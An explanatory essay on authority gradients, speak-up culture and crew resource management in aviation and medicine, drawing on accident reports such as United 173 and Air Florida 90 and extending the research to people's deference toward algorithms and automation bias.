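# Authority gradients, speak-up culture and deference toward algorithms

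## Authority gradients, speaking up and deference to algorithms

An authority gradient is the difference in perceived power and standing between members of a team. It is steep when juniors hardly dare to question their seniors, and shallow when rank has little effect on who says what. For about fifty years, researchers in aviation, and later in surgery and other parts of medicine, have studied the failures that steep gradients cause, in which a senior makes a mistake, a junior notices or could notice it, and nobody says anything that changes the outcome.

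Much of the advice that pilots, nurses and loan officers receive today comes from software. A program estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate or a borrower will default, and presents the estimate as an objective result. Sometimes the estimate is wrong and the person reading it has enough information to tell. Whether the lessons from aviation and surgery about challenging a captain or surgeon can help that person depends on the obstacles juniors faced in the older research and on who backs the software.

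### Steep, flat and reversed gradients

In this literature, speaking up means raising a concern, doubt or correction with someone who can act on it. Organisational researchers also call it "voice". Complaining to a colleague afterwards does not count. An important borderline case is a hint that the captain mistakes for small talk.

The NHS Leadership Academy's *Leadership as Position*, a training module for British health-service staff, traces the term "authority gradient" to aviation, where pilots and co-pilots communicated badly under stress if they differed greatly in experience, perceived expertise or perceived authority. Writers usually credit the fuller phrase, "trans-cockpit authority gradient", to Elwyn Edwards, a British human-factors researcher. Antti, a poster on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, searched for the original source under two possible dates, 1975 and 1988, but found only other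 people's citations of it.

The word "perceived" matters in the definition. James Albright points out in *authority gradient* that seniority, culture and the organisation's climate help to set the gradient, as well as formal rank. A friendly superior does not necessarily flatten it. In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), the NASA psychologist H. Clayton Foushee quotes a co-pilot's confidential report about a captain who was climbing through the altitude assigned by air traffic control. The co-pilot first mentioned it too softly for the captain to hear. He then repeated it and pointed at the altimeter, and the captain descended. The co-pilot described the captain as "very approachable" and blamed his own habit, which he thought many co-pilots shared, of double-checking everything before speaking.

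Airlines put a second pilot in the cockpit partly to catch the first one's errors, and a steep authority gradient is dangerous because it can keep the second pilot from pointing them out. With a flat gradient, a crew that is short of time may keep discussing, or each member may assume that somebody else is handling the problem. A flat gradient can also keep people quiet. According to the aviation-safety page *Authority Gradients*, people under an overly democratic leader may go along with the majority and keep their own view to themselves.

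The authority gradient can even reverse. Antti mentions the 1990 runway collision at Detroit as a rare case in which captain and first officer swapped roles. The captain of one aircraft had in effect handed the lead to a first officer who sounded sure of their position in the fog but was wrong.

Crew resource management (CRM), the training that grew out of this work, teaches crews to use all available people, information and equipment, including by questioning the captain, but it has never tried to abolish command. Shively, Lachter and colleagues observe in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that CRM skills make teams more egalitarian while one person stays in charge. Firm leadership doesn't have to silence anybody either. Foushee cites a study of airline pilots by the psychologist Robert Helmreich, in which concern for the goal and concern for the group both predicted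 how well crews coordinated.

### United Airlines 173

The accident that did most to establish CRM happened near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978. *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the flight almost minute by minute from the cockpit voice recorder.

United Airlines Flight 173, a DC-8 with 189 people aboard, was approaching Portland when the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a heavy thump. A green light came on for the nose wheel but not for the main wheels. The captain circled at 5,000 feet while the crew worked through the checks and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for roughly an hour at about 220 pounds a minute.

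The other two men in the cockpit did talk about fuel. At 17:46 the first officer asked how much was left, and the flight engineer answered five thousand pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain the same question. At 17:50 the captain asked for landing figures that allowed for another fifteen minutes in the air. The first officer repeated "Fifteen minutes?", and the flight engineer warned that this would run them low on fuel. At 18:02 the engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it", and the captain replied with instructions about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on touchdown. Four minutes later the engines began to fail. The first officer said they were losing one, and the captain asked why. The aircraft crashed in a wooded suburb at about 18:15, killing ten people, including the flight engineer.

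In all that time, nobody stated how many minutes of fuel remained. The Board blamed the captain first, for not monitoring the fuel and not responding properly to his crew's remarks. It did not settle whether the other two crew members had failed to fully grasp how critical the fuel state was or had failed to get their concern across.

Assertiveness training may help a flight engineer who knows that the tanks are nearly empty and does not press the point, but it does nothing for one who has not worked out how long the fuel will last. The Board's analysis, reprinted in AVweb's *Close-Up*, leaned towards the view that the crew was unaware of the fuel state, since otherwise somebody would have mentioned the time left. Later retellings lean the other way. A sidebar on CRM in the same AVweb article describes a first officer who knew that fuel was low but failed to express his concern convincingly.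 The FAA's account, *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, counts a single remark about the fuel state, but the subject comes up in the transcript at least five times before the first engine failed. The best-known example of a crew failing to speak up may therefore be partly an example of a crew failing to notice the problem.

The crew certainly had an authority gradient. The captain had far more flying time than either colleague, which, according to the FAA, may have made them more willing to rely on him and slower to question him. They also had a duty to speak up, because United's operations manual required crew members to tell the captain immediately about any departure from safe practices.

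United had fitted a new digital fuel gauge system that May, and the Board found that it indicated the fuel accurately. The captain was wrong about the fuel, but nobody used the reading to challenge him in a way that required an answer.

### How CRM grew and spread

After Portland, the NTSB asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to teach "flightdeck resource management". The training was to include participative management for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else in the cockpit.

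In the NASA report *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions*, Ruffell Smith (1979) put airline crews through a complete simulated trip at two levels of workload. Foushee describes how Boeing 747 crews left New York for London, had to shut down an engine because of an oil-pressure problem, and then had to decide where to land in poor weather with a failed hydraulic system, while a member of the cabin crew kept asking for help at bad moments. Errors rose on average with workload but varied widely between crews. The speed and order of the crews' decisions also varied widely, and "seemed related" to how well captains managed the resources on the flight deck.

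Foushee attributed most of the problems to poor coordination and few to a lack of technical skill. Some of the more serious errors occurred when one crew member interrupted another during a task. But Ruffell Smith had not designed the study to examine group behaviour, and a pattern across crews cannot show that training captains to manage differently would improve the results.

According to the UK CAA's *Flight-crew human factors handbook* (2023), a 1979 conference concluded that most pilot-related errors were failures of interpersonal skills, communication, decision-making and leadership, and United set up the first comprehensive CRM course in 1981. The Flight Safety Foundation (1995) describes two precursors, team training for American military flight crews in the 1950s and a Pan American programme that followed a series of accidents in the Pacific in the 1970s.

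Some pilots took the early courses' sessions on personality types as an attack on themselves or their colleagues ("with some justification", the CAA concedes), and instructors left pilots to work out how the material applied to flying. Shively and colleagues describe a later shift towards behaviour that instructors can observe and crews can practise in a simulator.

The CAA also notes that cockpit voice recorders capture only what is audible, which pushed the first CRM courses towards leadership and communication and away from attention and monitoring. That bias matters for Portland, where what the crew knew has to be inferred because the tape could record only what was audible. The CAA admits that nobody knows exactly how CRM training has affected the role of human factors in accidents.

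Medicine borrowed the vocabulary a little later. The NHS Leadership Academy credits *To Err Is Human*, a report on medical error by the American Institute of Medicine, with introducing the authority gradient to doctors in 2000. Hospitals had already begun to use parts of crew resource management (CRM). For instance, when a doctor inserts a central venous catheter, an observer who usually ranks lower ticks off each step on a checklist and is supposed to speak up if the doctor breaks sterility. As in a cockpit, a small team in an operating theatre works under time pressure with one person in the lead. But surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses belong to separate professions, so the team has more than one hierarchy.

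Both fields also developed structured challenge protocols, which are agreed sequences of steps or phrases for raising a concern and escalating it if nobody responds.

### Psychological safety

The other central concept, psychological safety, comes from a 1999 paper on work teams by Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard Business School. It is a team's shared belief that members will not be punished or humiliated for raising questions, concerns or mistakes. Because it describes what people expect to happen after they speak, it can coexist with a steep authority gradient. For example, a revered surgeon may be known for thanking student nurses who correct her.

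People easily mistake psychological safety for confidence, which is belief in one's own judgment. A junior doctor can feel sure that a dose is wrong and still expect to be punished for saying so. Psychological safety also differs from trust. A nurse who trusts a surgeon completely may stay silent, assuming the surgeon has already seen the problem. A psychologically safe team need not be comfortable either. Members who can object without penalty will object more, which may make meetings less pleasant.

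### Deferring to a machine

Deference to an algorithm means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own judgment, whether or not this is justified. "Algorithm" here covers anything from a fixed formula for heart attack risk to a large language model.

Automation bias is the narrower tendency to use a machine's output instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output although other information contradicts it. For example, a nurse gives an adult dose recommended by dosing software even though the chart on the same screen gives the patient's age as six. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour on a scan because the detection software did not mark it.

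Both errors are hard to establish in a single case. The radiologist might have missed that tumour without any software, so researchers need a comparison group that works unaided. A doctor who weighs the output against the chart and decides to follow the software has deferred to it without showing automation bias, even if the software turns out to be wrong.

### Three versions of the transfer question

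Suppose a hospital uses a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A nurse thinks a patient is getting worse. The obstacles she faces in raising her concern depend on whether the program's score supports it.

- **Challenging a machine.** The score is low, and the nurse has to decide whether to act against it. If she does, that is an override: a person's decision to depart from a single machine output. The program has no rank and cannot humiliate her. Her employer can, and so institutional backing matters, meaning the rules, targets and sanctions with which an organisation stands behind a machine's output.
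- **Challenging a person who relies on a machine.** The senior doctor points to the low score and wants to send the patient back to the ward. The nurse faces the old authority gradient, with an apparently objective number added to the doctor's side.
- **Using a machine's output to challenge a person.** The score is high and the doctor waves it away. Now the nurse can cite the program in support of her own concern, much as the crew of Flight 173 could have used the gauges.

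Research on human hierarchies applies most directly where a senior person is still in the conversation. When a nurse faces only the program, it is less clear what speaking up would mean, because it requires someone who can act on the concern. Shively and colleagues nevertheless argue, by analogy and without trial evidence, for extending CRM to automation. They reason that machines now suggest courses of action and monitor the people who work with them, and that pilots should treat them as teammates.

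Deference is often right, so more challenge is not always better. Good instruments and models beat unaided judgment on many tasks, and the captain at Portland should have deferred to his fuel gauges. A mistaken challenge to a captain may waste only a few seconds, because the captain still makes the decision. But the person who doubts a machine is often the one who decides, so a mistaken doubt can directly affect the outcome.

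In a hypothetical example, a program gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Its user doubts 40 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones. If she overrides every answer she doubts, correcting the wrong ones but making the right ones wrong, 105 errors remain, more than double the program's original 50. If she instead runs a reliable second check on each answer she doubts, 10 errors remain after 135 checks. An experiment that reports only how often people resisted wrong outputs would give her a score of 80 percent in both cases.

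## Why people stay silent, and which of the reasons apply to a machine

Unlike the user in that example, who acts on every doubt she has, people often keep doubts about a superior to themselves. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries, and 34 recalled at least once feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The subject they most often avoided was the poor performance of a colleague or superior, which is roughly what a co-pilot has to bring up when the captain makes a mistake. The interviewees all came from part-time MBA classes at one university, so the proportions are rough, but the interviewers did ask people why they had stayed silent.

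*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) describes two judgements central to the decision to speak: whether speaking will change anything, and whether it will harm the speaker. About six more specific causes of silence underlie these judgements.

### Six causes of silence

The table combines the interviews with *Speaking up to prevent harm*, a review by Noort, Reader and Gillespie of 48 articles on speaking up about physical danger, most of them from hospitals. The review sorted 256 factors that researchers had linked to speaking up or staying silent. Its counts show how often a factor appeared, not how strong it was.

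| Cause of silence | Share of the 40 interviewees | Count among the 256 factors | Can a machine cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of sanction | 22.5% | 13 | Only through the organisation |
| Fear of embarrassment or a bad name | 30% | 7 | Mostly through people who find out |
| Harm to a relationship | 27.5% | 8 | No |
| Futility | 25% | 5 | Yes |
| Doubt about one's own knowledge | 32.5% | 10 | Yes |
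| Diffused responsibility | no category | 3 | Yes, and official approval adds to it |

The categories do not match exactly. The 13 covers fear of any bad consequence. The 32.5 percent covers people who mentioned their inexperience, short tenure or low rank, so it mixes doubt about one's knowledge with lack of standing.

**Sanction.** A program has no wish to punish anyone, but it can record that a nurse overrode it, and a manager can read the record. An employer could also have software automatically cut a worker's shifts after too many overrides, but people would have written that rule and could repeal it.

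**Embarrassment.** The interviewees dreaded labels such as "troublemaker" and "complainer". Milliken and colleagues suggest that they also worried that coworkers who believed the label would stop cooperating, which would harm their work and then their careers. These fears all depend on other people. A loan officer alone with a credit score has no audience when she disagrees with it, although she gets one if her overrides appear in a monthly report. She may still feel foolish when the score turns out to be right, so embarrassment probably has a small effect even when only the machine is involved.

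**Relationships.** Some interviewees feared losing the goodwill of people they relied on for information. Others wanted to spare someone embarrassment, like the man who kept quiet to avoid making his predecessor look bad just before he retired. A risk score can't be embarrassed, but the colleague who built it, or who has just quoted it to a patient's family, may well take offence if someone questions it.

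**Futility.** People stay silent when they think speaking up won't change anything, and this can be a bigger problem with a machine than with a boss. A stubborn surgeon might still be persuaded, but many programs can't take an objection into account. When a nurse ticks a box marked "disagree", the score stays the same. If she has the authority to override the score, she can still act on her objection for that patient. But reporting the mistake will seem futile if the program repeats it with the next patient and nobody reads her reports.

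Futility may matter more than its place in the table suggests. According to SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, some evidence suggests that apathy is a more common reason for silence than fear. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), the second review with that main title, discusses a study of 33 countries that compared motives for silence with power distance, the degree to which a society accepts unequal power. Greater power distance was associated with more resigned silence and more silence meant to protect others, but not with more silence out of fear. Hierarchy may therefore keep many people quiet by convincing them that speaking up is useless, and a machine can have the same effect.

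**Doubt.** An employee who suspects an error may stay silent because she concludes that she is probably the one who is mistaken. This can also happen with a machine, since she only has to believe that it knows better than she does. In the review by Noort and colleagues, knowledge of the subject was among the more frequently reported factors, and it was nearly always reported as helping people speak up.

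**Diffused responsibility.** People also keep quiet because they assume that somebody else knows about the problem or is responsible for it. Of the 34 interviewees who had held something back, 26 believed that their co-workers also knew about the problem and were just as uneasy about raising it. Someone using a machine can also rely on the developers who tested it, the hospital committee that approved it, and the machine itself. For example, a monitor that gives no alarm can leave a nurse feeling that the patient is being watched.

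### The power to punish and perceived expertise

A captain can damage a co-pilot's career and usually has many more hours in the air. Power and experience go together so often, in cockpits and in operating theatres, that it is hard to tell which of them kept a particular junior quiet. The two are separate in a machine, which can seem highly expert but has no power of its own to punish.

Power makes people withhold their concerns, while perceived expertise makes them less sure the concerns are right. A junior doctor who is afraid of the surgeon still has her concern, and can tell a friend that evening or an investigator a year later. If she deferred to the surgeon's expertise, she may have no concern left to report, because by the end of the conversation she agreed with him.

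This is a problem for research on silence. Of the 50 studies that Noort and colleagues reviewed, 40 relied on people's own reports after the event. People who withheld a concern can report it, but those who were talked out of a concern, or talked themselves out of it, may not remember having had it. Fear may therefore be prominent in the literature partly because of the method.

The different reasons for silence also need different remedies. Three studies summarised by NYU Stern (a laboratory experiment and two employee surveys) linked silence to feeling that one has little power. The effect was much weaker among people who thought their supervisor was open to input. A welcoming supervisor makes it less risky to be wrong, which helps a frightened junior but does much less for one who thinks the supervisor is right. Similarly, a friendly on-screen message inviting feedback would do little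 for someone who thinks the software is right.

Expert advice can mislead people even when the adviser has no power over them. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians interpreted chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether the physicians believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

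### Why machines seem objective

Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine's output is probably better than what a person would have produced. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a questionnaire to measure it in three studies with a total of 1,129 participants. People associated machines with expertise, efficiency and fairness, but also thought of them as rigid, superfluous and complex.

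The shortcut makes some sense. A program has no favourites or career to protect, it doesn't get tired, and a fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same input. A nurse can easily explain a mistake by a surgeon who seems to be hurrying, but she has no similar explanation for a wrong number on a screen.

But a lack of motive rules out only some kinds of error. A sepsis program developed from the records of a hospital where doctors seldom tested young adults for sepsis would consistently underestimate their risk, even if its scores looked precise.

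"Algorithmic authority", a related and broader idea, is the standing that an output has because an automated process produced it, without any particular person vouching for it. Part of that standing comes from the machine heuristic and the rest from the institution, for instance when it prints the score at the top of every chart. The output is also awkward to question, because someone who sees only a score may have nobody to ask about it, whereas a co-pilot can ask the captain why he thinks the fuel will last.

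How much people trust machines depends on the task. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people making airline reservations revealed their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. That is trust in a machine's discretion, which is different from trust in its judgement. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, distinguish a positive machine heuristic (machines are more accurate and precise than people) from a negative one (machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgements). A nurse might accept a computed drug dose without checking it but dismiss a program's opinion on whether a patient is frightened.

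Labelling a source as "AI" may no longer be enough to change how much people believe it. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed 233 people a short factual tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference to how credible, objective or accurate the tweet seemed. It made a difference only among people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic, and only in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly also gave higher ratings overall, so the questionnaire may partly measure a general readiness to believe what one reads. A tweet is a weak test, however, because its readers had no employer telling them to rely on the bot and no long experience of it being right.

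### A model of the decision to speak

Milliken and colleagues compared the choice between speech and silence to a calculation of expected utility, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its likelihood. A simple version shows where power and expertise enter. A person speaks if

p × h × B > C + (1 − p) × E

Here p is her estimate of the chance that she is right, h is the chance that somebody hears her and acts in time, and B is the harm this would avert. C is the social penalty for making any challenge, and E is the extra penalty if the challenge turns out to be wrong. The benefit on the left comes only if she is right and someone listens, but she incurs C whenever she speaks up.

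The value of h depends on the listener as much as on the speaker. *Safety listening in organizations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) uses "safety listening" to mean how people respond to a call for action to prevent harm, and observes that failures of listening are often involved in safety incidents.

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the confidence a person needs before speaking becomes worthwhile:

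p > (C + E) ÷ (h × B + E)

All the numbers in the next table are invented. In every row B is 100 and E is 15.

| Situation | p | h | C | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Result | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, steep gradient | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 20.5 | Silence | 38% |
| Senior, flatter gradient | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 24 | 13.5 | Speech | 19% |
| Machine believed to be nearly always right | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 13.5 | Silence | 16% |
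| Senior on a steep gradient who relies on that machine | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 23.5 | Silence | 38% |
| Senior on a steep gradient, machine supports the junior | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 16 | Speech | 38% |

In the first two rows, the junior is equally sure of herself. Flattening the gradient halves the confidence she needs to speak up, from 38 to 19 percent, so she does. With the machine, there is no social penalty left to remove. The user needs even less confidence than the junior on the flatter gradient, but she stays silent because she thinks she has only a 10 percent chance of being right.

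The last row describes a person who uses a machine's output to challenge someone. The captain or surgeon is as intimidating as before, but the output makes the junior more confident that she is right. It may also reduce the social risk of speaking up. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed intensive-care staff in simulated emergencies. In *Human-AI teaming*, they argue that the hurdles to speaking up are mainly social, and that people who speak "on behalf of the AI" may be less afraid of blame and loss of face.

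The user in the third row may be making the correct choice by staying silent. If she really has only a 10 percent chance of being right, then on these numbers she should accept the output. But she can easily underestimate that chance if she relies on the program's overall error rate. The program in the earlier hypothetical example was wrong 5 percent of the time, so a user who goes by that rate will put her chance of being right at 5 percent. But she did not pick the answers she doubted at random, and 40 of her 135 doubts, about 30 percent, were correct. With C at 0 and h at 0.8, an estimate of 5 percent gives a benefit of 4 against a cost of 14.25, so she keeps quiet. The correct estimate gives 24 against 10.5, so she would speak up. An employer who tells staff only that a program is 95 percent accurate could silence people who have good reason to object.

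She can also challenge the machine by asking for another blood test, which has a smaller downside if she is wrong than overriding the score and starting treatment. If E falls from 15 to 5, a user who thinks she has only a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected loss of 4.5 and an expected gain of 8, so it makes sense for her to ask.

Noort and colleagues conclude from this kind of reasoning that when speaking up has little downside and prevents serious harm, rational people should raise many false alarms for each correct one. In the second row, speaking up is worthwhile for anyone who is at least 19 percent confident. At 19 percent, a person would be wrong about four times for every time she was right. A captain who wants his crew to speak up has to accept those false alarms.

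The model leaves out a good deal. Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people remember frightening things more easily, so they may overestimate C. Morrison adds that people often stay silent without weighing anything. They assume that contradicting a superior is dangerous, often because they learned this early, and the assumption can keep them quiet even with a boss who would have been glad to listen. The co-pilot who blamed his own habits rather than his approachable captain may have been an example.

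A more technical objection is that the inequality treats speech and silence as opposites, so that a gain in h can make up for a rise in C. In her later review, Morrison reports a meta-analysis and a six-month study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan that cast doubt on this. Speaking depended most on whether people thought they had an impact, while silence depended most on psychological safety. A person can therefore offer many suggestions and still hold back a concern she is afraid to raise. The model is more useful for sorting the causes than for predicting what any one person will do.

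### Predictions, and errors that nobody notices

If people defer to machines mostly because they fear other people, that deference should largely disappear when they work alone and anonymously and lose nothing by disagreeing. If they still follow wrong outputs then, either they trust the machine's expertise or they have missed the error. Experiments on obedience to machines can help test this, provided that participants aren't deferring to the experimenter as they would to a boss.

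Assertiveness training should achieve little for someone alone with a program, because C is already close to zero. Practice on cases where the program fails should achieve more, since it gives her a better idea of when to trust her own doubts. Penalties for overriding the program should silence even people whose confidence is well founded. A user who has a 30 percent chance of being right and would otherwise speak up stays silent once the penalty for any override exceeds 13.5 on the invented scale.

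The most distinctive prediction is that when a senior relies on a machine, a junior may need both a flatter gradient and more confidence before she speaks up. In the fourth row of the table, she is silent. If training flattens the gradient to the level of the second row but leaves her confidence at 0.1, the benefit is 8 and the cost 16.5, so she stays silent. If she learns where the machine fails and her confidence rises to 0.3, but the gradient stays steep, the benefit is 15 and the cost 20.5, so she is still silent. With both changes, the benefit is 24 and the cost 13.5, and she speaks. Researchers who tested either remedy alone could therefore find no effect and wrongly conclude that it was useless.

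All of this assumes that the person has a doubt. Morrison does not count someone with nothing to say as silent, and *The sounds of safety silence*, by Noort, Reader and Gillespie, similarly defines safety silence as withholding a concern when encountering a hazard. Yet "hazard noticed" accounts for only 2 of the 256 factors in their earlier review. Researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether people noticed the problem at all, which is the question left open at Portland.

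The gap may be wider with machines, because people often use a program so that they don't have to look for themselves. A radiologist who never saw the tumour has no p to estimate. To tell him apart from a colleague who saw something and deferred to the software, a researcher has to find out what each of them noticed, for example by tracking their eye movements or asking them to mark anything suspicious before the software's marks appear.

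## Accident investigations, surveys and field studies of silence toward seniors

Accident investigators, like a researcher studying that radiologist, often cannot tell whether a silent first officer had noticed the captain's error.

The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents at US airlines from 1978 to 1990, all of which it had already blamed at least partly on the crew. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA about the results, reports 302 crew errors. There were 232 "primary" errors, such as skipping a checklist or continuing a bad approach. The other 70 were monitoring or challenging failures, in which one crew member did not catch another's error.

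At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents (84 percent), and first officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures. According to the NTSB's full study, the uncorrected error was a cause of the accident in 53 of the failures and a contributing factor in 12 more. In 19 accidents, a failure of this kind came after the last causal error, often when the crew had one remaining chance to avoid the crash.

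The Board's category includes both errors the other pilot missed and errors he saw but didn't mention, so the 84 percent figure does not show how often pilots stayed silent.

A good part of the silence probably comes from inattention, which can happen without any fear of the captain. In *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002) point out that airlines typically left monitoring off the non-flying pilot's list of duties, which included tasks such as working the radio and the flaps. A first officer who put off entering takeoff data to watch the captain taxi might be criticized for the delay rather than thanked. They also cite a study of incident reports in which 89 percent of monitoring errors happened while pilots were busy with another task.

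The types of error that crews let through suggest that authority played some part. The Board found that 11 of 73 procedural errors (15 percent) went unchallenged, compared with 28 of 51 errors in tactical decisions (55 percent). These are minimum figures, because the Board counted a failure to challenge only where it had enough evidence. The most common tactical error was to continue an unstable approach when the captain should have climbed away to try again. The Board observed that a first officer can point out a forgotten transponder without argument, but that questioning a decision to land may look like questioning the captain's authority.

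But decisions like these are also harder to recognise as errors. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decisions were failures to act, and there is no obvious moment when a failure to act becomes a mistake. A first officer can wait a few more seconds, hoping the captain is about to act. The problem continued after the study. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB called for assertiveness training after a 2009 crash in which the first officer did not press the captain about continuing an approach with faulty flaps.

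### Who was flying

In more than 80 percent of the 37 accidents, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Airline pilots commonly take turns flying, so captains fly about half of all flights. With flights divided equally, an 80-20 split in accidents would mean that an accident is four times as likely when the captain is flying.

The Board also looked at the 15 accidents it thought least likely to be biased on this point. The captain was flying in 13 of them, a ratio of 6.5 to 1. Chance is a poor explanation even with so few cases, because if both pilots were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in 13 or more of the 15 about once in 270 tries.

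A better explanation is that captains do more of the dangerous flying, because they can choose to keep the controls in bad weather or take them when something starts to go wrong. The fourfold figure holds only if captains do half of the dangerous flying as well as half of the total. If they do 65 percent of the dangerous flying, the ratio falls to about two, and if they do 80 percent, the difference disappears.

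A real difference in risk could have causes other than silence. In Ruffell Smith's simulator study, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying the aircraft. A captain who is only monitoring has more attention to spare for decisions and can take over from a first officer without persuading anyone. The first officers' inexperience may also have mattered. In the 32 accidents with information on this, 53 percent of the first officers were in their first year in the job. The Board declined to draw any conclusion from the captains' share alone.

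### The GAO's count

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found a much lower figure a few years later. Its *Human Factors* (1997) reviewed the NTSB's reports on 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30 percent of them. In about 15 of those, or nearly a third, the pilots had failed to apply CRM principles. The share rose to half among the serious accidents in which somebody died.

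The GAO's 15 accidents are about 9 percent of the 169, far below the NTSB's 84 percent, but the two agencies counted different things. The NTSB started from major accidents that it had already attributed to crews and looked for any error that a colleague had let through. The GAO included many minor accidents, such as injuries in turbulence and collisions with vehicles on the ground. It looked for poor teamwork in general, which can include a captain who does not delegate or a crew that does not ask air traffic control about a thunderstorm.

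In one of the GAO's examples, a junior failed to question a senior. In July 1994, an airliner approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, ran into windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The captain, who was not flying the plane and had probably become disoriented, ordered the first officer to push the nose down. The first officer obeyed, and 37 people died. He had only moments to recognize that the order was wrong, and it is unclear from the GAO's summary whether he did.

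### Accidents in which somebody spoke

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Their assistants marked each remark in which a crew member raised a hazard, and found at least one in all but two of the accidents. This complicates the idea that crews crash because nobody speaks.

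This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the count includes captains' own remarks and has no time limit. In one example, from United Airlines 173, the first officer said "We can't make anything" after the engines had begun to fail. A crew can also raise one hazard and miss the fatal one, so the result does not contradict the NTSB's.

The transcripts show more about what happened after someone spoke. On Kalitta Flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing airspeed while the captain looked for a light on the ground and asked where it was. The aircraft stalled and crashed. In 33 of the accidents, crew members repeatedly ignored or rejected each other's concerns. Juniors raised somewhat fewer concerns on flights where people listened badly, though listening explained less than 5 percent of the variation in how many they raised.

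Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened to juniors less than to captains. That finding needs checking, because the published test statistic, F(1, 229) = 1.345, gives a p-value of about 0.25, but the paper reports 0.002.

Neither the NTSB's figure nor this one measures how much speaking up helps, because both come only from flights that crashed. Suppose captains at each of two airlines make 1,000 serious errors. At one airline, first officers challenge 900 of them. Accidents follow 5 percent of the challenged errors and 50 percent of the others, so there are 45 accidents with a challenge and 50 without. At the other airline, first officers challenge only 100 errors, and accidents follow 5 percent of all errors, challenged or not, so there are 5 accidents with a challenge and 45 without.

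At the first airline, where a challenge cuts the risk of a crash by nine-tenths, investigators would find silence in 53 percent of accidents. At the second, where a challenge has no effect on the risk, they would find it in 90 percent. To tell the two airlines apart, they would also need to know about the errors that did not end in a crash.

Airlines guard such data closely, but observers have sat in on ordinary flights. Sumwalt and colleagues cite an archive of more than 2,000 audited flights, in which crews failed to detect 64 percent of their unintentional errors. However, an observer may mistake a first officer who noticed an error and kept quiet for one who did not notice it.

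### Air Florida 90

The best-known case of an ineffective warning is Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737 that took off from Washington National Airport in heavy snow on 13 January 1982. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, investigators believed ice and snow had plugged the probes that feed the engine gauges. The gauges showed the planned takeoff thrust, but the engines were producing far less.

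The first officer was flying. Seconds into the takeoff roll he said that something didn't seem right, and then that it was not right. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there is eighty", referring to their speed in knots. The first officer said he didn't think so. About fifteen seconds later he said that maybe it was right, and two seconds after that, "I don't know." The aircraft stalled just after leaving the ground, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. The NTSB cited the captain's failure to abandon the takeoff when his attention was drawn to the instruments as part of the probable cause.

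Ute Fischer of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Judith Orasanu of NASA discuss this exchange in a paper reprinted in Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*. They suggest that the first officer failed because he only hinted at a problem, without stating what he suspected or asking the captain to stop. Before takeoff he had also remarked on the icicles and suggested checking the wings again, and the captain answered that they would be leaving in a minute. A listener can take a hint at face value and miss the request in it, or mistake politeness for indecision. The first officer's hint during takeoff was so vague that the investigators had to guess whether "that" referred to the slow acceleration, the quiet engines or the position of the thrust levers.

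But the first officer really was undecided. While they waited to depart, he had attributed a difference between the two engine readings to hot exhaust from the aircraft ahead and said the ice would come off the wings as they gained speed. During the takeoff roll, he briefly talked himself out of a doubt that was correct. More assertive wording might have made the captain stop, but the first officer would have needed to be surer of what he was seeing to use it.

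The gauges also supported the captain's view that everything was normal, with a reading that was precise but wrong. The first officer was challenging both the captain and the gauges, based on a general impression that the aircraft was too slow and too quiet.

### How pilots word a correction

Linguists call softened or tentative wording "mitigated speech". *Crew Communication as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, an early NASA study by Goguen, Linde and Murphy, used the degree of mitigation as one of its main measures of how crews talk. Fischer and Orasanu cite later work by Linde, who found that captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect.

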